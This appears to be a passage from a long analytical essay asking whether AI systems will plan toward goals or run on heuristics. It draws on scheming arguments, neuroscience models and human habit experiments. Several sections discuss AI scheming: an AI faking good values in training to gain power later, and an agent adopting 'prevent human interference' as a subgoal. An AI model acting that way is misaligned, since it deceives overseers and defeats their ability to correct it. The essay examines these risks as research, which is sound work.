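The most general version of the argument comes from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI system might behave well in training in order to gain power later. People can usually work out how to do a task they have never done, and they often do a decent job at the first attempt. A teacher organising her first school trip abroad will think of transport, permission slips and someone who speaks the language, and will make a new plan if the coach firm cancels. Carlsmith infers that people have some kind of "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", an ability to reason from ends to means that works for almost any end. He expects AI systems that match people across equally diverse tasks to have one too.

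He also has a reason that doesn't depend on the analogy. Developers want AI systems that can do many different things and cope with new obstacles. Explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal suits that purpose, unlike rules of thumb that fail when circumstances change.

Carlsmith also concedes that pressure to act quickly within a limited range of situations favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with the right instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, even though the same instincts would mislead her in the cryptocurrency market. Every mind has limited resources and has met only some kinds of situation, so even a very advanced AI system won't always gain by reasoning more explicitly. Carlsmith therefore expects systems at or somewhat above human level to keep some brittle habits.

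Defenders of the heuristic-policy claim can build on this concession by arguing that the range may be wide. A language model has learned from a large share of everything people have written, so most of a professional's working week may lie within that range, and a task that looks new may be a combination of familiar ones. An amortised policy might then cover most of the job. Carlsmith's argument requires training to include tasks so varied that stored responses are no longer enough. I think training on projects that last weeks is more likely to meet this condition than training on single answers, because a long project keeps producing situations that nobody has met in quite that form.

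### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Discussions of AI risk often picture a mind with two separate parts. One part, the "goal slot", holds the goal, and the other holds everything the mind uses to pursue it, such as knowledge and reasoning about means. If the content of the goal slot changes, the rest of the mind can stay the same and pursue the new goal. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

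Carlsmith describes the difference as a spectrum and says he is not fully clear about it. Systems at one end seem to pursue a goal but stop promoting it when their surroundings change slightly. Some writers call them "sphex-ish", after a digger wasp that, in a much-repeated story, goes back to inspect its burrow every time someone moves its prey. Systems at the other end find a new route to the goal whatever changes. Carlsmith puts people somewhere in the middle, since they can follow a rule such as "honesty is the best policy" for years without calculating whether honesty serves their other aims.

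A system with messy motives can still be dangerous, and Carlsmith's evidence for this is that humans are messy and seek power. An ambitious politician driven by vanity, old resentments and a habit of winning may have no single aim that explains her career, but she can still plan a coup. If mixed motives can produce the same plan, the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe does not require an AI that perfectly maximises one goal.

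Messiness changes some predictions about scheming, however. If goals and skills are mixed together, a small adjustment in training cannot swap one goal for another without affecting the skills. Turning an honest system into a schemer might require changing its habits, tastes and patterns of attention at the same time. A schemer might also be worse at its work. Carlsmith imagines two applicants for a factory farm job. Bob loves animals and wants the wages for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work itself. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion slows him down however hard he tries. Carlsmith adds that plenty of people perform well for ulterior reasons, including spies in governments they despise.

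Scheming may also require more planning than the training tasks do. AlphaStar, a program trained to play the video game *StarCraft*, adapts well enough to win but is brittle in other respects. To be a schemer, it would have to play well because it had calculated that doing so would bring it power after training, which takes much more goal-directedness than winning the game.

Carlsmith states the sceptic's objection well. The sceptic insists that "It's a policy", describes the model as a tangle of processing that scores well on its training tasks, and says that calling it goal-directed means no more than this. The sceptic grants that the model may do things elsewhere that look competent, but says nobody knows that those things will work toward the same goal.

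Pope and Nora Belrose made a related objection in AI Optimists' 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They target the argument that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a well-behaved system because schemers can have many different goals, while a well-behaved system can have only benign ones. They reply that similar counting would predict that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, which mostly doesn't happen. They also deny that a goal is a distinct thing inside a mind that drives its behaviour. One critic of the essay judged this denial to be probably mostly right about language models and wrong about humans. If so, humans are a poor guide to whether language models come to pursue goals. But the objection applies mainly to the clean picture, because the messy one doesn't assume that goals are a distinct part of the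 system.

The sceptic's speech is harder to answer, because *Scheming AIs* assumes that the systems it discusses pursue goals and asks which goals they would have. Carlsmith says that confusion about goal-directedness is among his top candidates for how the whole discussion of AI alignment might be misguided. The human case shows that messy goal pursuit can be effective, but it cannot show that a given training process produces goals that remain coherent in unfamiliar situations.

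### How a thought about cake becomes a plan

Carlsmith does not explain how a brain turns a mix of impulses into a plan. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a mechanism in a series of online posts on how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learned and thought on the same principles as the brain. AGI here means AI that can do whatever people and human societies can do with their intelligence. Byrnes announced a substantial revision of the series in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* and was still rewriting parts of it in June 2026.

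Byrnes holds that the whole brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in a broad sense of the term. For example, a child who burns his hand on a stove learns from the pain and then uses what he knows about the world to avoid stoves. Many researchers reserve the term for programs that simulate the future one step at a time. Byrnes agrees that evolution did not build such a procedure into the brain, though he thinks people may sometimes learn one.

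His model has three main parts. One is the thought generator, roughly the cortex, which produces thoughts such as memories, plans or a decision to stand up. A person's knowledge and perceptions limit which thoughts she can have, so she can imagine a cat on her desk but cannot make herself see one.

The thought assessors are hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors, many of them in the striatum. Each takes in the current thought and predicts one signal, such as whether a sweet taste is about to arrive. Together, their predictions form a scorecard for the thought.

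The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, receives the scorecard and combines it with its own information about things such as hunger and pain. Its circuits are mostly innate, and it does not understand the world. It responds with a signal that Byrnes calls valence, the brain's overall assessment of whether the thought is good or bad. A thought with high valence persists, takes control of the muscles and leads to further thoughts, while a thought with low valence disappears and the generator produces another.

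Choosing therefore often means comparing thoughts one after another. Byrnes imagines a fish swimming left towards its cave when the way to a feeding reef opens on its right. The thought of the reef briefly replaces the thought of the cave, and the fish turns only if the new thought has the higher valence. Rats may do something similar. In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded brain activity in rats at a fork in a maze and reported that the rats represented first one route and then the other.

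Byrnes's main example is a slice of *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cream cake, which he ate once and has wanted again ever since. As he raised the first forkful, his assessors predicted something mildly pleasant. The taste reached innate circuits in his brainstem, which reacted far more strongly than the assessors had predicted. The steering subsystem sent back a correction that changed the assessors, and from then on, any thought that included eating this cake received a higher score.

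That alone might produce only daydreams. But the assessors have also learned, very early in life, that some thoughts are closer to coming true than others. An idle thought about food is often followed by thoughts about how to get it, those thoughts by a workable plan, and the plan by a meal. Each stage acquires some value from the stage that tends to follow it, so an idle thought of cake scores a little, a possible way of getting one scores more, and a decision to ring the bakery scores more still. The brain favours whichever thought scores better, so it tends to move from musing to planning to placing the order.

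It is unclear what marks one thought as closer to reality than another. Byrnes once gave more weight to how strongly the thought activates the idea of eating the cake. A reader objected that vividly imagining a mouthful activates that idea more than looking up a cash machine in order to buy eggs, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating cake. Byrnes rewrote the passage in January 2026 and now leaves the question open.

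The model also explains why someone who feels sick today will feel slightly repelled by the idea of ordering a cake for next week, even though she knows she will be well by then. Her steering subsystem reacts to her present nausea. She may still order the cake if she likes to think of herself as a sensible person who plans ahead.

Byrnes's assessors learn values from experience, as a model-free learner learns a value for pressing a lever, but they attach those values to thoughts about the future instead of to actions in a situation. An untried plan can therefore score well the first time someone thinks of it, because it ends in something the assessors already rate highly. If Byrnes is right, the kind of learning that produces habits also produces planning once the learner has a good model of the world.

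Byrnes himself calls this a hypothesis, and many neuroscientists draw a sharper line between planning and habit. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, based on recordings in monkeys, describes neurons in the caudate, part of the striatum, whose estimates of each option's value took account of how the task worked. These estimates switched accordingly when a choice led to a rare result. Neurons in the striatum also represented current and previous rewards with opposite signs, as a model-free prediction error would. The two kinds of signal lay close together, which fits either two systems working side by side or one that mixes them. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that the brain's model-based and model-free representations largely overlap, but that habit depends on separate circuits. That would support Byrnes on planning but count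 against a single system for everything.

A more damaging reply, which applies to rats as well as babies, is that in Byrnes's model evolution provides the loop that evaluates thoughts. A baby's learning therefore does not show that training would build such a loop in a network that starts without one. Like shard theory, the model also assumes that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject that assumption.

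By Byrnes's own account, the cake example is evidence about a kind of AI that nobody has yet built. Future programmers would have to design it to learn as the brain does, with a place in its code for a reward function, the rule that determines what counts as good. He doesn't claim that today's training methods would reproduce the loop. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* puts language models in a profoundly different class of algorithm, whose abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. Developers also train these models by reinforcement, so the accuracy of that description depends on how much of their ability comes from each kind of training.

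Byrnes also denies that every such system would seek power. He thinks the danger comes from preferences about the state of the world weeks, months or years ahead, because only these make it useful to gather resources and options first. People have a mixture of these and other preferences. A developer could try to build an AGI without long-range preferences, but Byrnes thinks it would achieve little and that a less careful competitor would soon overtake the developer. This last step of the argument depends on what companies will want to build, as well as on how learning works.

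### Overriding old heuristics by reflection

Shard theory has trouble explaining how people change their minds quickly. Someone who has given to local charities since childhood may read an argument for utilitarianism, the view that one should do the most good overall, and start sending the money elsewhere. If her behaviour came from competing shards that reward had strengthened over the years, her lifelong habit should outweigh a week-old conviction. She might also give up pork after reading a convincing case that pigs are sentient, because eating it now conflicts with her belief that killing is wrong.

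One proposed extension of shard theory explains such cases by adding a planner, which might be separate from the shards or might be a group of advanced shards that specialise in planning. Either way, it uses a general problem-solving ability to find plans that satisfy the person's shards as far as possible, giving more weight to the stronger ones. It can also try to weaken shards it judges harmful to the rest, as when a person with a crippling fear of spiders sees a therapist.

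The planner has to interpret the shards before it can serve them, since many are only responses to a situation and don't specify a good outcome. A person who flinches at spiders may treat the flinch as an unwanted reflex, or she may conclude that she dislikes spiders and try to keep them out of her house. Someone brought up to follow moral rules may come to value the rules themselves or may see them as a means of making people happy. The planner can get this wrong, which would explain why clever arguments sometimes persuade people to adopt simple and mistaken ideologies. The proponent calls the account speculative but considers it very plausible that AI systems would develop in the same way, first acquiring heuristics and then a planner that turns them into goals.

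The most worrying example is a person trapped in a surveillance state. If she values her life enough, she can work out which opinions the authorities want to see and display only those, suppressing her natural reactions. She needs no previous practice at holding those opinions. An AI system with the same ability could show its trainers the values they were looking for, and its behaviour in training would then reveal little about its goals.

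A defender of heuristics has two good replies. The first is that people override their habits much less often than they mean to. Someone who likes the thought of learning Swahili but finds the work dull can spend years intending to study it without opening a book. The second is that an apparent override may be one learned response overriding another. A convert may give up pork because she has long disliked seeming inconsistent, or because she wants her new friends' approval, and neither requires a general planner. Byrnes, who does believe in planning, suspects that people's wishes about their own desires come disproportionately from a drive for social status. The proponent grants that none of the examples refutes basic shard theory, and that a strong enough trigger, such as love for a child, can still defeat the planner.

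The surveillance case is the hardest to explain in this way, because the right performance depends on what the particular regime wants to see. Even so, the argument extends to AI only if training rewards a system for noticing conflicts among its own rules and acting on them. Tasks that demand consistency over a long project might do this, but tasks that the system can complete one rule at a time would not. The two kinds of learner also differ in that a person can wear down a habit over months of practice, whereas a network whose connections stay fixed after training can only override the habit each time it detects the habit while reasoning.

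### Builders who add the planner

The last argument is that developers will add goal-directed control to AI systems whether or not training alone produces it. A cognitive neuroscientist who spent more than two decades working on computer models of the brain accepts that shard theory describes ordinary reinforcement learning well, but thinks it wrongly assumes that developers will leave AI systems in that condition. Human brains have steering subsystems, by which the researcher means the parts that direct thought and action towards goals (a broader use of the term than Byrnes's). Language models and most systems trained by reinforcement lack them, and adding one would make such systems much more capable.

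The researcher distinguishes three ways of steering. In the weakest, a component called a critic learns to predict future reward, and developers use its predictions only to train the rest of the system. The resulting behavior resembles habit, such as opening the fridge in passing when not hungry. A critic can also guide choices as the system makes them, as in game-playing programs that search ahead.

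In the strongest kind of steering, the system represents an explicit goal, such as founding a business, and uses it to direct its planning. It can work backwards from the goal to actions that might achieve it, and it can split a large task into smaller ones by the same process that set the goal. This ability is useful for almost any complicated project, so developers have a strong incentive to add it. The danger is that one of the smaller tasks could be "prevent human interference".

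Adding goal-directed control to a language model can be as simple as asking it to write a plan for achieving some goal and then work through the steps. When the researcher set out the argument, such agents had done nothing very impressive, and experiments had found only weak gains from splitting problems into parts. By 2026 even the proponent of copied planning accepted that language models were agentic, which suggests the prediction about ability was broadly right.

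Someone who accepts the heuristic-policy claim could agree with all of this, because the claim is about what deep learning produces, and a planner that developers add afterwards is no evidence against it. That reply is correct, but it removes most of the reassurance people take from the claim, because the finished product would still plan, whichever part of it did the planning. The argument assumes very little about training. The underlying model must be able to propose sensible steps and carry them out reliably, and the written goal must actually control what it does. If the model follows its plan only partly, the system will be less capable and also less dangerous.

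The researcher sees an advantage in this route because developers can state such an agent's top-level goal in ordinary language, and shaping one steering component may be easier than shaping everything a network has learned. That advantage shrinks if developers also train the model itself to complete long tasks. Such training can spread the ability to plan throughout the network's connections, leaving no single part that developers can inspect and correct.

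## The case that human minds settle little about AI

People both form habits and make plans, so each side of the dispute can find what it expects in the human case. A third view is that the comparison is weak evidence for either side, because psychologists and writers on AI risk mean different things by "goal-directed", brains and artificial networks learn differently, and humans are only one example of a capable mind.

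### Planning and steady pursuit

In 2020 Adam Shimi, a writer on AI safety, came across a section on habitual and goal-directed behaviour in a textbook on reinforcement learning. His post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* asks whether psychologists and AI safety writers mean the same thing by "goal-directed". He took the AI safety meaning from Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which calls a system goal-directed if one can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out which behaviour best achieves some goal.

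Shah imagines two tic-tac-toe players. One works through every possible reply, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rule so that three in a row loses. The player that looks ahead adapts at once, while the one with the table loses to almost anybody. Shimi thought this contrast closely resembled the one between planning and habit, but he left open whether they were the same.

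Commenters gave him reasons to think they were not. One pointed out that several strong game-playing programs choose their moves without a model of the game and still seem fairly goal-directed. The same commenter gave the example of a robot that escapes from mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. The robot has no map, but it reaches the exit of any maze whose walls all join up. Planning and reliably reaching an outcome are therefore separate properties, and there are systems with both, either one, or neither.

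| | Still reaches the outcome when circumstances change | Fails when circumstances change |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored responses inside** | The wall-following robot in a new maze; a chess network that never looks ahead, in a new position | The tic-tac-toe player with a table of moves, after the rule changes |
| **Planning inside** | The tic-tac-toe player that works through the replies, after the rule changes | A satnav with an old map, after the council closes a road |

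The chess network shows how well a system can play using stored responses. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games between people and used Stockfish, a chess program that looks ahead, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a network on these 15.3 billion estimates. The network predicts the chance of winning for each move available now and plays the move with the highest chance. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles began from a position in its training data.

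Looking ahead still improves play. In the same team's tournament between programs, Leela Chess Zero had a rating of 2418 when it relied on its network's evaluations of positions and 2858 when it also ran 400 simulations per move. A player rated 440 points above an opponent can expect to earn about nine-tenths of the possible score.

Leela also has a network that goes straight from a position to a move, and this network rated 2292 without any search. Suppose its owner wants it to lose. A search program needs only a new instruction to prefer lost positions, but this network has nowhere to enter that instruction, so it will keep playing winning moves until someone retrains it. Its play is habitual by the standard of the devaluation test, though to an opponent it looks like a determined attempt to win. Psychologists treat stopping when an outcome loses its value as a sign of goal-directed control,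 while writers on AI risk fear a system that keeps going.

Planning can also serve a trivial goal. Shah describes an agent that searches all its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter "A". A reader objected that the example works only because the agent scores the names of actions, which a better definition could forbid. A satnav avoids that objection. It compares many routes but scores them only by journey time, so nothing in its search would lead it to resist when the driver switches it off.

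Evidence that people rely on habit does not show that their behaviour is brittle, and evidence that they plan does not show that they maximise anything. The psychology behind the comparison is also unsettled, since Miller and colleagues suspect that planning comes in degrees.

How a system works inside still matters for predicting what it will do in untested situations. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares two maze-solvers, one that searches and one that uses good rules of thumb. A reader added that the two would behave alike only in the mazes people had tried. Similarly, OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game *Dota 2*, learned by playing against itself, and Shah notes that anyone who knows this can guess which unfamiliar tactics would defeat it.

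Some philosophers doubt that anyone can measure goal pursuit objectively. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition under which a mouse has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that assuming it has this goal predicts its moves. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random fits the assumption as well as one that is searching. The definition also doesn't settle whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers must first choose examples of systems that have goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

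Experiments can distinguish between particular descriptions of an animal's goal. By using two foods, for example, Adams and Dickinson showed that their rats were not simply working for food in general. But no set of experiments can exclude every other description, so an AI developer would have to decide which possible goals are dangerous enough to test for.

### How brains and language models learn

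Many animals can do much that they have not had time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) concludes that the genome encodes most animal behaviour. One example relevant to planning is the map of its surroundings that a rat has in its hippocampus, a brain region where individual cells become active in particular places. Such a map appears the first time young pups explore open ground outside the nest. Rats have to learn each new place, but the tendency to make maps is innate. This strengthens the objection that brains inherit the means to plan and artificial networks do not, which favours the view that AI will stay heuristic.

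However, evolution cannot have supplied everything. Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues write in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2022) that the genome can hold only a tiny fraction of the information needed to specify a brain's connections. It must instead contain compact rules for growing a brain, and a developer or a training process might find rules that do the same job. Zador also notes that humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, so the objection is probably weaker for people than for rats.

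Evolution also gave humans motives. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lists strong innate drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction, which natural selection favoured. Companies instead select language models for solving set problems and pleasing users. An ambitious politician is therefore weaker evidence about AI than she seems, because her desire for power may be inherited rather than a result of her ability to plan. This supports doubts about the catastrophe argument, although a system without such drives could still seek power as a means to something else.

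Researchers disagree about how brains and language models differ in the way they acquire their abilities. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes all the competent behaviour of brains to reinforcement, in contrast to language models' imitation. Karpathy thinks that animals use reinforcement only for tasks such as motor skills. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi replied that people seem to use it for thinking too, because he predicts himself and others better when he assumes this. If Byrnes is right, human minds become a better guide to AI systems as developers rely more on reward in training, but if Karpathy is right, they may remain a poor guide even then.

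Karpathy also expects language models to have more uneven abilities than animals. An animal has to handle many tasks at once, often against rivals, and one failure can kill it, whereas a language model faces no such threat when it miscounts the letters in a word. This supports the heuristic side for now, but the support weakens as developers train models on longer and more varied work.

People keep learning throughout their lives, while a typical language model starts every session with the same fixed connections. In people, repeated plans can become habits. In Miller and colleagues' model, repetition strengthens even an action that a person chose deliberately each time. A network with fixed connections cannot turn plans into habits this way. All its habits come from training, and unless it keeps notes, it must work out an unfamiliar job afresh every time.

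This difference supports both sides. The system has to reason more because it cannot form new habits while in use, but it also needs an outside record to carry a long-term aim from one session to the next. The difference may not last. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

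The clearest argument for expecting AI to be goal-directed is that the limits on human thinking may apply to it less strongly. *Less is More* (2025) traces those limits to the need to react quickly and to the brain's limited energy supply, which restricts how much a person can hold in mind at once. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) adds that people can pass on only a little of what they know, and suggests that machines without these limits may lack the features of human intelligence that the limits produced. If people rely on habit mainly to save effort, an AI system in a data centre has less need for it, though some need remains because each step of reasoning costs the system's owner money.

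Language models also learn from what people have written. Karpathy said in an interview, which Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because they train by imitating people rather than by evolution. Human writing is full of plans, so a model can learn the steps of planning without the drives that lead people to plan. This supports the expectation that models will plan, but it makes any resemblance between models and people harder to interpret. A model may plan as a person does because capable learners generally come to plan, or because it has read millions of descriptions of people planning. The same two explanations apply when its lapses resemble a person's.

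Most of these differences concern language models, not AI in general. Byrnes expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to come from systems that work more like brains. He estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him and think language models are on a continuous path to it. If he is right, the human case will become more informative, because developers will have removed many of the differences on purpose.

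### One example of a capable mind

Karpathy describes animal intelligence as "only a single point (or a little cloud)" in a large space of possible minds. Eight billion people share their ancestry and the design of their brains, so they are not eight billion independent examples. Rats and monkeys add less independent evidence than one might hope, because they are related to us too. Zador sees no sign that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

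A small calculation shows how little one example can say about frequency. Let *p* be the proportion of all possible learned minds with roughly human abilities that plan towards distant goals. Suppose that, before looking at any example, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After one example that plans, Bayes's rule gives

probability that *p* is below *x* = *x*²

The chance that fewer than half of learned minds plan is then 0.5² = 0.25, down from 0.5 at the start. Even this drop overstates the evidence, because only a species that plans could carry out the inquiry. The inquirers would find that their own species plans even if planning were rare among learned minds.

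*Bounded Alignment* (2025) treats living agents as the archetype of general intelligence, and infers that people should expect AI to behave no better than well-behaved humans and trained animals. This inference would be reasonable if developers were reproducing the kind of intelligence animals have, but that is part of the dispute.

One example can still refute a claim about all cases, even if the example is a poor match for AI. The claim that learned systems cannot plan is false, because people learn much of what they know and use it to plan. The claim that capable minds must be coherent maximisers is also false, because people build power stations and run governments despite contradicting themselves.

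Defenders of either claim can narrow it, either by saying that only networks without evolved equipment are unable to plan or by saying that only superintelligence must be coherent. Byrnes attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the catastrophe argument, the view that superintelligence will behave like a maximiser, though a commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that Yudkowsky means all its preferences would concern future outcomes. Human examples can neither refute nor support the narrower claims.

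Some arguments for worrying about AI require only that goal-directed machines be possible. A reader of Shah's essay gave one that starts from the premise that at least some humans pursue goals at least some of the time. The reader argued that it is probably possible to build machines that do this better, and that some people will want such machines to serve their own goals. Others will then build their own to compete, and if nobody has learned by then how to specify the right goals, the result could be catastrophic. Evidence from humans supports the premise, but the later steps depend on engineering and people's incentives. By contrast, the claim that ordinary training tends to produce such agents without anyone intending it is about how often this happens, so it needs evidence from trained networks. Shah accepted the reader's argument but replied that there are more ways to avoid the catastrophe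 than finding the right goals for a goal-directed machine.

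## How much of human behaviour is habit

Human behaviour is evidence that AI systems will stay heuristic only if most of it is habitual. Psychologists have tried to measure how much of it is, and to find out whether habit is a separate system in the brain with its own way of learning. If habit and planning are one process at different levels of effort, "bundle of heuristics" and "planner" do not describe two kinds of mind.

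### Diaries of everyday life

A common estimate is that a third to a half of what people do is habit. It goes back to two diary studies in *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002). Students at a Texas university wore a wristwatch that chimed every hour, and at each chime they wrote down what they were doing and thinking about. They also rated how often they had done the same thing in the past month and how often they did it in the same place. Wood and colleagues counted an action as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same location.

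In the first study, 70 students kept a diary for one day, and 35 per cent of the actions they recorded were habits by this definition. In the second, 209 students kept one for two days, and the share was 43 per cent. The first diary allowed only one action per chime, so a student who was driving and listening to music had to pick one, and people tend to pick whatever needs their attention. The second allowed any number, which probably explains the higher figure. *Habits Across the Lifespan* (Quinn and Wood, 2005) used the same definition with 100 people aged 17 to 79, most of them connected with a fitness club, and found a share of 47 per cent. Older people were no more habitual than younger ones. *Habits a repeat performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) put the overall figure at about 45 per cent.

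The definition covers frequency and place but not whether the person still wants the outcome. Someone with diabetes who injects insulin at the kitchen table every morning has a habit by this standard, though she might stop the same day if her doctor told her the batch was contaminated. Washing and dressing were, unsurprisingly, the most habitual activities in the second student study, at 88 per cent of entries, but about a third of schoolwork counted too. A student may well sit down at the same desk with her textbook every afternoon out of habit, but she cannot read a new chapter that way.

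Wood and colleagues had some evidence that the habits they counted needed little thought. In the first study, students were thinking about something else during 60 per cent of their habits, but were thinking about what they were doing during 70 per cent of their other actions. Because habits might be easier activities, the researchers also compared habitual and non-habitual cases of the same activities, watching television or driving. Students were thinking about something else in 64 per cent of the habitual cases and 46 per cent of the others. This is good evidence that practice frees attention, but not that people would carry on with an action that had become pointless, which is how the lever experiments define habit.

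In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) distinguished between habit prompting someone to start an action and habit helping them carry it out smoothly, which earlier diary studies had not done. Over a week, 105 people in the UK and Australia reported six times a day what they were doing and how far it was habitual and intended. By their own account, habit prompted 65 per cent of their actions and helped them carry out 88 per cent, and 76 per cent matched their intentions. At least 41 per cent of the actions were therefore both prompted by habit and intended (65 + 76 − 100).

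That overlap is a problem for the view that habit and purpose are rivals. CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* gives the example of someone who makes a deliberate effort to switch from cereal to overnight oats and soon makes them without thinking. Her breakfast is now a habit, but she eats it because of a decision. A diary also gives every hour the same weight. Someone may decide over one weekend to take a job in another city and then catch the same train for ten years, and hourly entries would record the train hundreds of times and the decision once or twice, if at all. The diary studies support the claim that people repeat themselves a great deal and often don't attend to what they are doing, but they don't show whether people first chose those repeated actions by planning.

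### Training people until they stop caring about the outcome

Experimenters can run a devaluation test on people after brief or long training, which diary studies cannot do. If practice affects people as it affected Adams's rats, the group with long training should keep responding after the outcome is devalued.

Tricomi and colleagues reported such a result in 2009. People in a brain scanner saw abstract pictures and pressed keys at their own pace to earn two kinds of snack. Sixteen of them trained for one day and 15 for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. When they went back to the keys, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

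Nobody else had published a similar effect of long training in people by 2018, when de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to find one. In the first experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid an electric shock to the left or right wrist by pressing the matching foot pedal. Of these, 36 had six practice trials and 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. If longer practice had built a stronger habit, the students with 99 trials should have been more likely to keep pressing that pedal, but they were not. A version with a loud noise instead of the shock, a computer game played for rewards and two attempts to repeat Tricomi's snack experiment also showed no effect of longer training.

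Small samples do not explain these failures. Judging by the size of Tricomi's effect, eight people per group would have been enough to replicate it. De Wit and colleagues used at least 24, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect half as large. A better objection is that participants practised too little. In the shock experiment, "long" training meant 99 trials in a single session, very little compared with years of driving the same route home.

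Pool and colleagues published a larger, preregistered test in 2022. Four laboratories repeated the snack experiment, and again three days of training had no more effect than one. Gera and colleagues, who put their participants in a scanner as Tricomi had, found the same. In each study, most people in both training groups had not cut down on the unwanted snack at all, and a minority who had cut down sharply accounted for the average drop. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that one day is enough, and that longer training adds little.

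Some participants keep pressing for a snack after they have eaten their fill of it. If they do this out of habit, people form habits very easily. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that many of them still want the snack. Someone who is full of crisps knows she won't have to eat the ones she earns, and may be happy to take them home. She may also be pursuing another goal, such as relieving boredom or earning as much as possible because she thinks a good participant would.

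To avoid the problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and made one of the two outcomes cost the participants money. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three. The longer training again gave no sign of strengthening habits, but this time most students adjusted to the change. Those who seemed to act from habit had more often misunderstood the instructions. The researchers then reanalysed data from Pool's and Gera's teams and found that apparent habits there also depended on how well the meal had put people off the snack. This seems to explain the earlier results better, because it accounts for which people kept pressing.

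Other experiments test whether a cue can drive an action it was never trained with, regardless of what the action is worth. Eder and colleagues had 41 people play stockbrokers in a scanner. The players learned which symbols went with which invented currency and, separately, which buttons earned which currency. When a symbol appeared, they pressed more for its currency. The experimenters then announced that one currency had become worthless, and its symbol lost its influence.

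Eder and colleagues had expected players to feel the old pull and resist it, so they predicted more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that many researchers connect with effortful self-control. Activity there fell instead, which suggests that the players had taken the new value into account and had little to resist. An earlier experiment with lemonade fits this. People stopped responding to the cue for a lemonade that the experimenters had made unpleasant, but only if they had to drink it straight after the test.

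At least one experiment has succeeded where others failed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who trained on a smartphone app in their daily lives became less sensitive to devaluation with longer training. The proposed explanation is that real habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar surroundings and over many short sessions, and that a laboratory provides none of these conditions. More time may not be enough, though. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that people's pressing levelled off after only three blocks of training, and that three days of training produced no habit that the test could detect.

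These experiments weaken the claim that people are mostly heuristic. In simple tasks, people who know what an action brings usually stop when it no longer brings anything they want, however much they have practised. But the laboratory makes stopping easy, because the experimenter announces that the outcome has changed, and the participant has nothing else to think about and knows she is being watched. Outside the laboratory, people often have to notice for themselves that a routine no longer serves any purpose.

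### Habits that show only under time pressure

A habit might also not show because people correct it before they act. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by controlling how long people had to prepare each response. Participants learned which key to press for each of several symbols, practised for days, and then had to learn a new arrangement in which some of the keys had changed places. They tended to press the old key when they had to answer almost at once, but pressed the new one when they had a little longer.

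Habit prevails only briefly. In the experiments in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switched back and forth between two sets of learned responses, and some had practised one set much more than the other. Those people favoured the well-practised set when they answered within about half a second to a second, but this bias had largely disappeared by two and a half to three seconds. Because the same people behaved differently at the two speeds, tiredness or a general weakness of will cannot explain the errors.

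In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can control a habit even when they have to act quickly. Sixty people pressed one of four keys whenever a target appeared in the matching position on a screen, with a limit of 600 milliseconds. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a hidden sequence of 12 positions, repeated 40 times per block, and most people learned it without noticing. Every six or seven trials, two targets appeared together and participants had to choose between them. One paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and participants knew which positions were the good ones. The next position in the sequence was sometimes the good target and sometimes the bad one.

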